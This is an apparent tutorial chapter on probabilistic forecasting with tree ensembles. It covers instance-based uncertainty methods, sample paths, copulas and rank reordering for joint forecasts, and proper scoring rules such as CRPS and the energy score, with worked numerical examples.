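On all ten datasets, the conformal intervals had between 87% and 92% coverage, while the level set forecaster's coverage ranged from 76% to 95%. Its coverage was probably low on some datasets because it groups training cases by forecasts from a model fitted to those same cases. If the model overfits, the outcomes in each group lie too close together. The level set forecaster still had far lower quantile losses on the Facebook and MEPS (medical spending) data. Hasson and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using the level set forecaster's quantiles as the starting point for conformalized quantile regression.

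### Letting the trees choose similar cases

Two cases can have the same forecast for different reasons. A model may forecast sales of 2 units for one product because its price is high, and for another because it is out of season. The two cases follow different branches, so the trees contain information about this difference.

*Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees* (Brophy and Lowd) presents IBUG, a method that measures the similarity of two cases by counting the trees in which they share a leaf. In a boosted model, one shared leaf is weak evidence that two cases are similar, but cases that share a leaf in every tree have received all the same corrections.

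For a new case, IBUG finds the *k* most similar training cases and computes the variance of their outcomes. It then forms a normal distribution, or one from another chosen family, with this variance and the boosted model's forecast as its mean. The forecaster chooses *k* on validation data, then corrects variances that are consistently too small or too large by multiplying them all by a constant or adding a constant to them all. The outcomes of the similar cases can also determine the shape of the distribution. On wine ratings, a smooth curve fitted to these outcomes gave a better likelihood than the normal distributions of a competing method.

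Brophy and Lowd used 22 data sets and counted a win only when the difference in CRPS was statistically significant. IBUG beat NGBoost on 17 data sets and lost on 2, and it beat PGBM on 11 and lost on 2. Against the CatBoost models of Malinin and colleagues, it won on 9 and lost on 8. Averaging the outputs of IBUG and the CatBoost models beat IBUG alone on 15 data sets and lost on one, so the two methods seem to capture different information.

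Adjusting the variances on validation data significantly improved the CRPS of every method in the comparison: the CatBoost models on 17 data sets, IBUG and PGBM on 13 each, and NGBoost on 9. It made no method significantly worse on any data set. The adjustment requires only one extra number, so it is worth trying with any model that predicts a variance.

IBUG's main drawback is slow prediction. It must check every training case that shares a leaf with the new case, and some LightGBM leaves contain more than half of the data. Comparing leaves in only the first few per cent of the trees made prediction roughly 10 to 100 times faster, usually with little loss of quality.

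For random forests, Rhodes and colleagues propose RF-FIRE, which builds an interval from the out-of-bag errors of similar past cases, meaning those to which the forest gives a weight above zero. It adds the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of these errors to the new forecast. If the quantiles are −2 and 3, a forecast of 20 gets an interval from 18 to 23. On a volatile day, when similar cases had larger errors and the quantiles are −10 and 15, the same forecast gets an interval from 10 to 35.

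A quantile regression forest pools the neighbours' outcomes, so its interval widens if the neighbours have different means. RF-FIRE pools their errors, which removes much of this effect. If two neighbours had forecasts of 17 and 25 and outcomes of 18 and 24, their outcomes are 6 units apart, but their errors, 1 and −1, are only 2 units apart.

The number of neighbours controls the balance between local detail and reliable coverage. Using every training case gives the fixed-width intervals of Zhang and colleagues. Rhodes and colleagues found in tests that about 200 neighbours were generally enough to reach the target coverage, and that the intervals were usually narrower than the fixed-width ones.

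On 35 data sets and five coverage levels, RF-FIRE had an average score of 1.97, compared with 1.85 for fixed-width out-of-bag intervals and 1.76 for quantile regression forests. Higher is better, but Rhodes and colleagues designed the score themselves:

score = 1 / [width × (1 + |coverage − target|)]

This formula rewards intervals that are too narrow. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval is 22% narrower than a 90% interval, and it would score 17% higher than the correct interval if presented as a 90% interval. That gap is larger than the 12% between RF-FIRE and quantile regression forests, so the averages don't establish that RF-FIRE's intervals are better.

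### When a conformal wrapper does not help

All these methods add information that a point forecast lacks. But a model trained to predict a distribution already estimates the spread for each case, and a conformal wrapper may make that estimate worse.

Landsgesell and colleagues tested this in *ScoringBench* with TabICLv2, a pretrained neural model for tabular data that predicts many quantiles. They used the software package CREPES to convert its predictions into conformal distributions. The conversion did not improve the model's score for prediction intervals or its other proper scores, and the converted predictions ranked well below the originals on CRPS. It also did not necessarily bring coverage closer to its target when they measured the gap separately in each test portion of the data.

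Their explanation is that proper scores reward calibration and sharpness together. TabICLv2's training loss approximates the CRPS, so the model has already learned to balance the two, and the wrapper disturbs that balance. The quiet and volatile days above show how this can happen. A model with the correct standard deviation for each kind of day gives 90% coverage on both. Replacing its intervals with fixed-width ones leaves average coverage at 90% but makes the intervals 30% wider on average and lowers coverage on volatile days to 80%.

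TabICLv2 is not a tree ensemble, and wrappers that keep the model's own interval widths, such as conformalized quantile regression, should degrade the forecast less. If a boosted model already predicts a distribution, the forecaster can compare the original and wrapped versions on a later validation period, using both a proper score and coverage.

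## Sample paths: forecasts of whole possible futures

Most of the intervals and distributions described so far concern a single time step. A shop whose supplier delivers every two weeks has to stock enough for both weeks together, so it needs to know how likely demand is to be high in both. Separate forecasts for the two weeks do not give that probability, however accurate they are.

### Marginal and joint distributions

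A marginal distribution is the predictive distribution for a single time step. A joint distribution covers several time steps and how they depend on each other.

Suppose demand in each of the next two weeks is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the total is normal too. The 0.9 quantile for each week is 125.6, and the two quantiles add up to 251.3. The total has a mean of 200, but its variance depends on the correlation ρ between the weeks:

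20² + 20² + 2 × ρ × 20 × 20 = 800 × (1 + ρ)

| Correlation | 0.9 quantile of the total | Chance that the total exceeds 240 | Chance that at least one week exceeds 125.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 236.2 | 7.9% | 19.0% |
| 0.5 | 244.4 | 12.4% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 251.3 | 15.9% | 10.0% |

The weekly forecasts are identical in every row. Unlike means, quantiles generally cannot be added. If the weeks are independent, a very busy week usually comes with a more ordinary one, so a stock of 251.3 would be enough 96.5% of the time instead of 90%. Adding quantiles can also give too low a total. The slow-selling product from leaf A has a median of 0 on each of two independent days, but the median of its two-day total is 3.

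Assuming independence can understate some risks and overstate others. In the table, it gives the lowest chance of a high total but the highest chance of at least one busy week, because busy weeks tend to occur together when the correlation is high.

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that marginal distributions cannot settle such questions. The proof uses two joint distributions that have the same marginals but give different answers. In one, both weeks always land at the same quantile level, so a week at its 0.9 quantile comes with another at its 0.9 quantile. In the example, this gives a 15.9% chance that the total exceeds 240. In the other, the levels are opposite, so 0.9 comes with 0.1, and the total in the example is always exactly 200. Both pairings are possible for any continuous marginals, so a forecaster always needs further information or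 an assumption about how the steps depend on each other.

### Answering questions by summing and counting

A sample path is one complete possible future, drawn from the joint distribution. Software can store the joint distribution as a collection of such paths. *GluonTS* (Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues, 2019) describes a Python library that does this with, for example, 1,000 paths. The table shows five paths for a shop that has 200 units in stock and expects no delivery.

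| Path | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total | Stock runs out in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 85 | 270 | week 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 330 | week 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 130 | 125 | 375 | week 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 225 | week 3 |
| 5 | 105 | 90 | 100 | 295 | week 3 |

Two of the five totals are above 300, so the estimated probability of selling more than 300 units is 40%. The estimated probability that the stock runs out in week 2 is also 40%. If paths 3 and 4 swapped their week 2 values, each week would still have the same five values, but the highest total would fall from 375 to 330.

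Radtke's blog post *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead*, on Minimize Regret, applies this method to a simulated monthly series. In the first example, the series represents a company division's costs, and managers want a 50% prediction interval for the whole year's total. Radtke sums the 12 months in each path and takes the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles of the totals, which gives a range from 1,760 to 2,145.

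In the second example, the series is demand for a product of which a company has 900 units in stock. A new order takes two months to arrive, and the company accepts a 10% chance of running out. Radtke computes the running total of demand along each path and finds the first month in which the 0.9 quantile of these totals exceeds 900. The company should order two months before that. To find the order size, Radtke assumes that the old stock is gone when the delivery arrives and adds up the next three months of demand along each path. The order size is the 0.9 quantile of these sums, which is 554 units.

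Radtke drew the paths from the same formula that generated the data, so the examples show how to use paths but not how well a fitted model would forecast.

Forecasters can also use sample paths to answer conditional questions. To see what a year would look like if demand in June were above its current level, they keep only the paths where this happens and count the outcomes among them.

### Which questions need paths

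Perez-Diaz and colleagues distinguish six forecasting tasks, and sample paths support all of them directly. The table shows what the other kinds of forecast can do.

| Task | Example | Marginal distributions | Point forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for each step | Furnace temperature each minute | Sufficient | Need past errors |
| Band for the whole horizon | Computer load over the next 24 hours | Need a dependence model or wider intervals | Need past errors over whole runs |
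| Probability of an event over the horizon | A weekly loss above a limit | Need a dependence model | Unsuitable |
| Time of crossing a threshold | A machine's vibration reaching its safety limit | Need a dependence model | Give one date without uncertainty |
| Total over a period | Demand in a holiday week | Give the mean only | Give the mean only |
| Realistic scenarios | Passenger loads for testing a metro | Need a dependence model | Give one baseline |

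Elsewhere in the paper, however, Perez-Diaz and colleagues list totals among the tasks that require only marginal distributions. This is correct for the expected total, but in the two-week example the 0.9 quantile of the total ranges from 236.2 to 251.3 with the same marginals.

Forecasters sometimes estimate the chance of staying below a limit over several time steps by multiplying the chances for each step, which assumes that the steps are independent. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that this method underestimates how long high values last. If pollution is above the legal limit today, it is more likely than usual to be above it tomorrow, so days above the limit tend to come in runs.

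### Bands for a whole path

Seven daily 90% prediction intervals do not form a band that contains the whole week with 90% probability. If the days are independent, the probability that all seven outcomes fall inside their intervals is only 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

One remedy is to divide the acceptable 10% miss rate equally among the seven days, which gives each day an interval at the level 1 − 0.1/7, or about 98.6%. If each interval has its stated coverage, the band contains the whole week at least 90% of the time, because the chance of missing at least one day is no more than the sum of the seven daily chances, which is 10%. This holds however the days depend on one another, but the band is too wide when they move closely together.

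Sample paths allow a more precise width. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe the following method:

1. For each step *k*, compute the center *m*_k and the spread *s*_k of the paths, such as their mean and standard deviation.
2. For each path, find the largest value of |*y*_k − *m*_k| / *s*_k over all the steps.
3. Let *c* be the 0.9 quantile of these largest values. The band runs from *m*_k − *c* × *s*_k to *m*_k + *c* × *s*_k.

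In the two-week example, a 90% interval for a single week extends 32.9 units either side of 100. A band that contains both weeks' values with 90% probability has to extend 39.0 units either side if the values are independent, but only 32.9 if their correlation is 1.

The band contains 90% of the simulated paths, but these may not resemble the real future. To correct the band, the forecaster can apply split conformal prediction to whole runs, using the largest scaled error in each held-out run as the score. Each run counts as one case, so a 90% band for a week needs errors from at least nine past weeks. The coverage guarantee also requires the runs to be exchangeable, and they may not be if weeks overlap or conditions change.

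### Why a line of point forecasts is too smooth

Suppose a bakery sells 10 cakes on an ordinary day and 40 on the one day each week when a regular customer places a large order. The order is equally likely to come on any day. The mean for each day is (6 × 10 + 40) / 7 ≈ 14.3 cakes, so the point forecasts form a flat line, even though every actual week has one day with sales of 40.

The line gives the correct expected total of 100 cakes a week. But if the bakery can make only 30 cakes a day, the line wrongly suggests that it will never run short. Averaging keeps movements that all possible futures share, such as a trend or a regular weekend rise, but cancels those whose timing is unknown, so a line through the averages does not look like a typical future.

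Drawing each day independently from its marginal distribution restores the peaks but not the pattern of one large order per week. About 34% of the simulated weeks would have no large order, and others would have two or more. Each path drawn from the joint distribution has exactly one.

### Simulating a path one step at a time

A model that forecasts only one step ahead can still generate paths, because a joint distribution is a product of one-step distributions. For three steps,

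*p*(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃) = *p*(*y*₁) × *p*(*y*₂ given *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ given *y*₁ and *y*₂)

where every term also depends on the known past. Lavine, Cron and West (2020), in *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models*, give a recipe for simulating paths from a statistical model this way. For a tree ensemble that predicts a distribution, the steps are:

1. Fill in the inputs for the next time step and compute the predictive distribution.
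2. Draw one value from it at random.
3. Treat this value as if it had been observed, and update the lag features and rolling averages.
4. Repeat the first three steps until the end of the horizon, which completes one path.
5. Go back to the last real observation and start another path.

In the second step, a forecaster using a quantile regression forest picks a past outcome with probability equal to its weight. With NGBoost or XGBoostLSS, the forecaster draws from the fitted distribution. With separate quantile models, the forecaster picks a random level between 0 and 1 and interpolates between the predicted quantiles.

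Recursive forecasting with a point forecast feeds back a single number instead of a random draw, which can cause large errors with trees. Suppose next week's sales will be 90 or 120 with equal probability, and a tree predicts mean sales for the week after as 80 if next week's sales are at most 100, and 150 if they are higher.

- Feeding back next week's mean, 105, gives a forecast of 150, because 105 is above 100.
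- In the sample paths, half the futures have 90 followed by a mean of 80, and half have 120 followed by a mean of 150. The true mean for the second week is therefore (80 + 150) / 2 = 115.

The first method overestimates the second week by 35 units, even though both the one-step forecast and the tree are correct. It would be accurate if the second forecast were a linear function of the first week's sales, because a linear function's average output equals its output at the average input. A tree's prediction jumps at each threshold, so the two generally differ. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of retail forecasting, nevertheless uses recursive point forecasts to predict several steps ahead with LightGBM, and describes the software as giving only point forecasts.

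Feeding back the 0.9 quantile at every step also does not give the 0.9 quantile of later steps or of a total, because it simulates a future in which every step is unusually high. If the two weeks in the first example are independent, the chance that both reach their 0.9 quantiles is only 1%.

Some other inputs, such as the weather, are also uncertain. If every path uses the same temperature forecast, the paths will vary too little, so the forecaster can give each path its own simulated weather.

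A trained tree ensemble also stays the same throughout a path, so the paths don't reflect uncertainty about the model itself. Lavine and colleagues update their model after every draw, as if the simulated value were new data. With trees, a forecaster could train several ensembles on resampled data and use a different one for each path.

### Joining separate models with a copula

Some forecasters avoid feeding forecasts back into the model by training a separate model for each horizon. *Multi-Horizon Explainable Queue Forecasting and Resource-Aware Decision Support for Intelligent Border Control* (2026) forecasts waiting times at a border this way, with different LightGBM models for horizons such as 15 and 120 minutes. It does so because errors can build up in recursive forecasts and because demand and staffing may change on different time scales. Further models estimate lower and upper quantiles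 at each horizon.

These quantiles are marginal forecasts, so they do not show whether a long wait in 15 minutes makes a long wait in two hours more likely. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off among neural models, where step-by-step models accumulate errors and models that forecast all horizons at once typically do not capture the dependence between them.

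A copula can supply the missing dependence. It is a joint distribution for quantile levels, so it can describe how often two weeks both exceed their 0.9 quantiles without referring to how many units those quantiles represent. By a theorem that Sklar published in 1959, any joint distribution can be written as

*F*(*y*₁, *y*₂) = *C*(*F*₁(*y*₁), *F*₂(*y*₂))

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the marginal distribution functions and *C* is the copula. If the weeks are independent, *C* multiplies the two levels, and both weeks stay at or below their 0.9 quantiles with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they always land at the same level, the probability is 0.9.

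The usual choice is the Gaussian copula, which borrows its dependence from correlated normal variables. For two days with correlation ρ, one path takes three steps:

1. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, *e*₁ and *e*₂. Set *z*₁ = *e*₁ and *z*₂ = ρ × *e*₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × *e*₂.
2. Convert each *z* into a quantile level with the standard normal distribution function.
3. Read each day's forecast at its level.

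Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the draws are 1.0 and −0.12. Then *z*₁ is 1.0 and *z*₂ is 0.40, and the levels are 0.84 and 0.65. If the first day's forecast is normal with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, its value at level 0.84 is 25. If the second day's forecast is the distribution from the earlier three-tree forest, its value at level 0.65 is 15. The path is 25 followed by 15. Only the dependence is Gaussian, so the marginal forecasts can have any shape.

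### Estimating the dependence from past forecasts

The correlation should describe the forecast errors. Suppose 60% of any deviation in weekly sales carries over to the next week. If the forecaster made both forecasts before a surprise of *e*₁ in week 1, the surprise causes an error of *e*₁ for week 1 and adds 0.6 × *e*₁ to the error for week 2. If the surprises in different weeks are independent and equally variable, the two errors still have a correlation of 0.51.

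In *Density forecast transformations*, Mogliani and Odendahl (2024) estimate these correlations in two steps. First, they find the quantile level at which each past outcome fell in its forecast distribution. For example, an outcome of 120 falls at level 0.84 of a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Then they compute the rank correlations of these levels between horizons and use them in a Gaussian copula. The forecaster needs past forecasts made before the outcomes were known, but doesn't have to change or retrain the models.

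They apply the method to economic data, for example to turn forecasts of quarterly growth into forecasts of annual growth. In a theoretical example with 12 monthly steps and a carry-over of 60%, accounting for the dependence improves the CRPS of the total by about 7% and two scores that emphasize the tails by 15% to 18%. In simulations where they estimated the dependence from 50 past quarters, the CRPS improved by about 3% to 7% when the dependence was moderate or strong. When it was weak, the copula did slightly worse than assuming independence, probably because the estimated correlations added noise.

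A simpler version needs only the correlation ρ between successive values of a series. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, use ρ² for values two steps apart, ρ³ for values three steps apart, and so on. They tested this on three pretrained neural models, which they also ran step by step for comparison. The dependence between values was generally as realistic in the copula's paths as in the step-by-step paths, or more so. On daily data, the copula's paths also had more accurate marginal distributions at longer horizons, because early errors in the step-by-step paths grew. On a series with a steady upward trend, some step-by-step paths stopped rising and others suddenly grew exponentially.

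The Gaussian copula can underestimate the chance of a long run of very bad days when such days tend to occur together, as in a financial crisis. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest a copula based on Student's t distribution, which assigns a higher probability to extremes occurring together.

### Reordering by historical ranks

The Schaake shuffle, which comes from weather forecasting, copies the dependence between weeks from past data without using a formula. Suppose a forecaster has drawn 90, 100 and 110 from the forecast for week 1, and 80, 100 and 140 from the forecast for week 2. The shuffle uses three past two-week periods to pair each week 1 value with a week 2 value.

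| Past sales, weeks 1 and 2 | Ranks within each week | New path |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 70 | 2, 3 | 100, 140 |
| 65, 60 | 3, 2 | 110, 100 |
| 40, 45 | 1, 1 | 90, 80 |

The first past period had the second-lowest sales in week 1 and the highest in week 2, so the first new path takes the second-lowest draw for week 1 and the highest for week 2. The method uses only the ranks of past sales, so it doesn't matter that they were much lower. The shuffle only reorders the draws within each week, so the marginal forecasts stay the same.

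*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 14 forecasting tasks with three pretrained models. All the methods used the same values drawn at each step and differed only in how they combined them into paths. With 100 paths, a Gaussian copula improved a score for dependence over time by 21.6% compared with independent draws, and the Schaake shuffle improved it by 20.1%. A copula with the same strong correlation for every series gave much of this gain, so even a rough assumption of persistence was much better than independence. A broader score that also reflects the marginal forecasts improved by only 2% to 3%, and the experiment did not measure whether the paths led to better decisions.

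Historical ranks are useful only if past dependence continues. If a shop's promotions used to last two weeks and now last one, its old sales will link consecutive weeks too strongly.

### Reusing whole runs of errors

A forecaster who has only point forecasts can build paths from the errors of past forecasts. Suppose the forecasts for the next three days are 100, 105 and 110. An earlier set of three-day forecasts had errors of −8, −12 and −15, so one path is 92, 93 and 95. Another set had errors of 5, 9 and 4, which gives 105, 114 and 114. The errors in each set have to stay together. Taking the first and third errors from one set and the second from the other would give 92, 114 and 95, which changes far more from day to day than either original path.

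Grothe, Kächele and Krüger (2022), in *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, apply a refined version of this method to electricity prices. Their point forecasts cover the 24 hours of the next day. They use the errors from the last 90 days to estimate both the distribution of errors for each hour and the dependence between hours. If volatility changes over time, a separate model first rescales the errors. Without this rescaling, drawing 90 values for each hour and reordering them by the ranks of the original errors returns the 90 original runs of errors.

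A Gaussian copula for 24 hours has 276 correlations, which is a lot to estimate from 90 days. Using historical ranks avoids estimating them, but gives only 90 patterns. Grothe and colleagues used a linear forecasting model, but their method needs only past forecasts and outcomes. It therefore also works with a tree ensemble, if the errors come from periods outside the ensemble's training data.

A distributional random forest could also predict sales on each of the next seven days jointly. To sample a path, we draw a past date according to its weight and copy the seven days of sales that followed it. This requires neither recursion nor a copula, but each path can only repeat a week that has already happened.

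### When paths are inaccurate or unnecessary

Sample paths have the same errors as the model that generates them, and generating more paths does not correct these errors. Recursion can also magnify them. Suppose a tree ensemble forecasts the daily change in sales and is too high by 1 unit a day. After 28 days, its paths are 28 units too high, and their 28-day totals are too high by 1 + 2 + … + 28 = 406 units. An ensemble that draws from past sales levels produces paths that are too low when sales are growing, because no step of any path can exceed the highest sales on record.

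Estimating the probability of a rare event also requires many paths. If an event has a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 paths contains it. With 1,000 paths, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Reducing this to 0.1 points takes about 9,900 paths. Simulating 1,000 paths over 28 days with a tree ensemble takes 28,000 predictions for each product, although the software can process all the paths for a given day together.

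A forecaster who needs only the total over one fixed period can train a model to predict it directly. For a shop with deliveries every two weeks, the target would be sales over the next 14 days, and a quantile model would estimate how much stock to order. This is simpler than generating paths and avoids assumptions about how sales on different days depend on each other. It is less practical when the shop needs totals for many overlapping periods, because separately trained models can contradict each other. One might predict a lower 0.9 quantile for the next 14 days than another predicts for the next 7, although the true 14-day quantile can't be lower if sales are never negative.

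Many decisions need only marginal distributions. A newspaper seller who throws away unsold copies can choose each day's stock from a quantile of that day's forecast. Radtke's example is a power company that must know whether a wind turbine will cover demand in the next hour.

Developers of pretrained forecasting models have often given up sample paths for this reason. Amazon's original Chronos model generated them. Its successor, Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), predicts 21 quantiles for each future step, and can do so for many steps at once. Perez-Diaz and colleagues report that the change to quantiles made forecasts more accurate and much faster, but users now need a dependence model for questions they could answer directly from the original's paths. An extended paper, also titled *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model forecasts 100 series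 in under a second. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, it was more accurate on average than CatBoost and LightGBM. It was also about 50 times as fast as CatBoost, counting CatBoost's training and tuning time.

Generating paths no longer has to be much slower. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural model that generates complete paths in one or two passes, so several paths take roughly as long as one set of quantiles from a comparable model. The paper compares it with other pretrained models on single-step forecasts and on a new benchmark that scores whole paths, including their totals, their highest values and the times at which they first cross a threshold.

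| Model | Output | Single-step score | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathFM (larger version) | Paths | 0.474 | 0.546 |
| TimesFM-3 | Quantiles | 0.490 | 0.487 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 0.473 | 0.470 |

TimesFM-3 was the most accurate for single steps, and PathFM was clearly the best for paths. To score the quantile models on paths, Yao and colleagues had to assume how the steps depend on each other. They tried two extremes, independent steps and steps that always share the same quantile level, and kept whichever did better for each model. Choi and colleagues improved the paths from Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 with simple copulas, so PathFM's lead might be smaller against quantile models that use them.

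## How probabilistic forecasts are scored, and how tree ensembles score

A single outcome shows how far a point forecast missed, but it can rarely prove a probabilistic forecast wrong. If a model gives a product a 70% chance of selling nothing tomorrow and it then sells 5 units, the forecast may still have been right. Forecasters therefore judge probabilistic forecasts over many cases. They check whether the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur and how precise the forecasts are, and they use scores that combine the two.

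### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of all the days to which a model gives a 70% chance of no sales, about 70% should pass without a sale. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, describe a common way to check a whole distribution, the probability integral transform (PIT). It is the quantile level at which an outcome falls in its own predictive distribution:

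*u* = *F*(*y*)

If the forecasts are calibrated and the outcomes are continuous, these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth below 0.1 and a tenth above 0.9. The levels cluster around 0.5 if the forecasts are too wide, and near 0 and 1 if they are too narrow. For example, if normal forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 but their errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20, 41% of outcomes fall outside the 90% intervals instead of 10%.

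Counts need an adjustment because many days can share the same level. The slow-selling product from leaf A sells nothing on 70% of days, and each of those days has a level of 0.7, so even the true distribution produces a large spike there. A common remedy is to replace the level with a random number, drawn between 0 and 0.7 for a day with no sales and between 0.7 and 0.8 for a day with 3 sales. The levels from the true distribution then spread evenly again.

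A forecast can be calibrated and still be of little use. A weather forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but gives no information specific to that day. A shop has the same problem if it pools all its sales into one long-run distribution when half of its products sell like leaf A and half like leaf B. Its 35% chance of no sales is right on average but doesn't show which products will sell. Landsgesell and colleagues warn that an even spread of PIT levels doesn't establish that the individual forecasts are right, because it is an average over all cases.

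The long-run forecast lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated a predictive distribution is. Forecasters measure sharpness by the average width of the prediction intervals or the average standard deviation of the distributions. For the shop, the long-run distribution has a standard deviation of 2.65. Separate distributions for the two kinds of product have standard deviations of 3.71 and 0.45, or 2.08 on average, so they are sharper, and they are also calibrated for each kind of product.

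Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a model could improve it without limit by issuing nearly certain forecasts every day. The usual aim is therefore the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated, a principle that Landsgesell and colleagues take from a 2007 paper by Gneiting and others.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, which reflects calibration and sharpness together. Let *S*(*P*, *y*) be the score of the predictive distribution *P* when the outcome is *y*, with lower scores being better. The rule is proper if, for every true distribution *Q* and every forecast *P*,

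average of *S*(*Q*, *y*) ≤ average of *S*(*P*, *y*)

when the outcomes come from *Q*. It is strictly proper if the two averages are equal only when *P* and *Q* are the same. A forecaster who wants a good score under a strictly proper rule should therefore state exactly what they believe.

Plausible scores can fail this test. Suppose a shop rates forecasts by the average probability they gave to the number of units sold, where higher is better. For leaf A, forecasting the true distribution gets a rating of 0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52. Forecasting zero sales with certainty gets 0.7, so this rating encourages false confidence.

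Taking the logarithm of the probability solves the problem. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecast gave the outcome, or of the density if the outcome is continuous. The true distribution now scores 0.94 on average, while the false claim of certainty averages infinity, the worst possible score, because it gives days with sales a probability of zero.

The logarithmic score is awkward for random forests because a quantile regression forest gives probability only to past outcomes. If a product has sold 3 and 5 units before but never 4, the first day with 4 sales gets an infinite score. *ScoringBench*, a benchmark by Landsgesell and colleagues, smooths such distributions before computing any score that needs a density, so the forest's result depends partly on the smoothing.

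### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, needs no density. It compares the cumulative distribution function with what happened at every threshold *x*:

CRPS = area under [*F*(*x*) − *I*(*x*)]²

where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the outcome is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the forecast is leaf A's distribution, which gives 0 a probability of 0.7 and gives 3, 5 and 12 a probability of 0.1 each. The table works out its score for two outcomes.

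| Thresholds | *F*(*x*) | If nothing sells | If 5 units sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.7 | 3 × 0.3² = 0.27 | 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.8 | 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 | 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 |
| 5 to 12 | 0.9 | 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 | 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 |
| CRPS | | 0.42 | 2.82 |

The score is 1.62 if 3 units sell and 8.42 if 12 units sell. If the forecast is true, its expected score is

0.7 × 0.42 + 0.1 × (1.62 + 2.82 + 8.42) = 1.58

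For a point forecast, *F* jumps from 0 to 1 at the forecast value, and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The score is therefore in the units of the outcome, here units sold, and can be used to compare point forecasts with distributions. The best point forecast for leaf A under this score is the median, 0, which has an expected CRPS of 2.0. Forecasting the whole distribution lowers the expected CRPS by 21%.

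To see why the CRPS is proper, take one threshold. If the outcome is at or below it with probability *p* and the forecast states *q*, the expected squared gap is

*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For leaf A, the first terms add up to 1.58 over all thresholds, which is the lowest possible expected score. Forecasting zero sales with certainty adds 0.42 from the second terms, for a total of 2.0.

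The CRPS also penalises calibrated forecasts that are not sharp, so separating leaves A and B lowers it from 1.14 to 0.88.

Two other ways of writing the score are useful in practice. When the forecast is a set of simulated values, software can compute

CRPS = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|

where *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast. If nothing sells, leaf A's distribution gets 2.0 − 1.58 = 0.42, as before. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so someone who has only a list of quantiles can approximate it.

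### Scores for intervals and paths

The interval score applies the same idea to a single prediction interval from *L* to *U* with miss rate α:

interval score = (*U* − *L*) + (2 / α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The interval score for a forecast interval with nominal coverage 1 − α is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the interval. The distance is zero if the outcome lies inside. If a 90% interval for a shop's sales runs from 10 to 30 units, it scores 20 when the shop sells 20 units and 20 + 20 × 3 = 80 when it sells 33. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, so the interval between those two quantiles of the outcome's distribution has the lowest expected score.

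The score discourages intervals that are too narrow. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a correct 90% interval has an expected score of 4.13. An 80% interval presented as a 90% interval scores 4.46, which is 8% worse. The mislabeled interval would have scored better than the correct one under the score that Rhodes and colleagues designed for their random-forest intervals.

Sample paths need a score that responds to the dependence between time steps. The energy score replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between whole paths:

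energy score = average of ‖*X* − *y*‖ − ½ × average of ‖*X* − *X*′‖

The distance between two paths is the square root of the sum of their squared differences across all steps. With only one step, the energy score equals the CRPS.

Suppose a shop sells either 10 units on both of the next two days or 20 units on both, with equal probability. One forecaster predicts exactly this. Another gives each day an even chance of 10 or 20 but treats the days as independent. Both forecasts have a CRPS of 2.5 on each day, but the energy score is 3.54 for the first and 4.27 for the second. The CRPS of the two-day total also differs, at 5.0 for the first and 6.25 for the second. Landsgesell and colleagues caution that the energy score gets worse at distinguishing good forecasts of dependence from bad ones as the number of dimensions grows. A shop that cares about monthly totals may therefore learn more by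 scoring the totals directly.

### How the choice of score changes the ranking

Every strictly proper score ranks the true distribution first in expectation, but different scores can rank two imperfect distributions differently. The table gives expected scores for leaf A, and the last column uses the pinball loss at level 0.95.

| Forecast | Probabilities of 0, 3, 5 and 12 | CRPS | Loss at 0.95 |
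|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Tail too short | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Tail too long | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The short-tailed forecast has the better CRPS because it gets the chance of no sales right. But its 0.95 quantile is 3 units instead of 12. For a shop that loses 19 on each unit it is short and 1 on each unit left over, following this forecast would cost 23 a day on average, compared with 10 for the long-tailed forecast.

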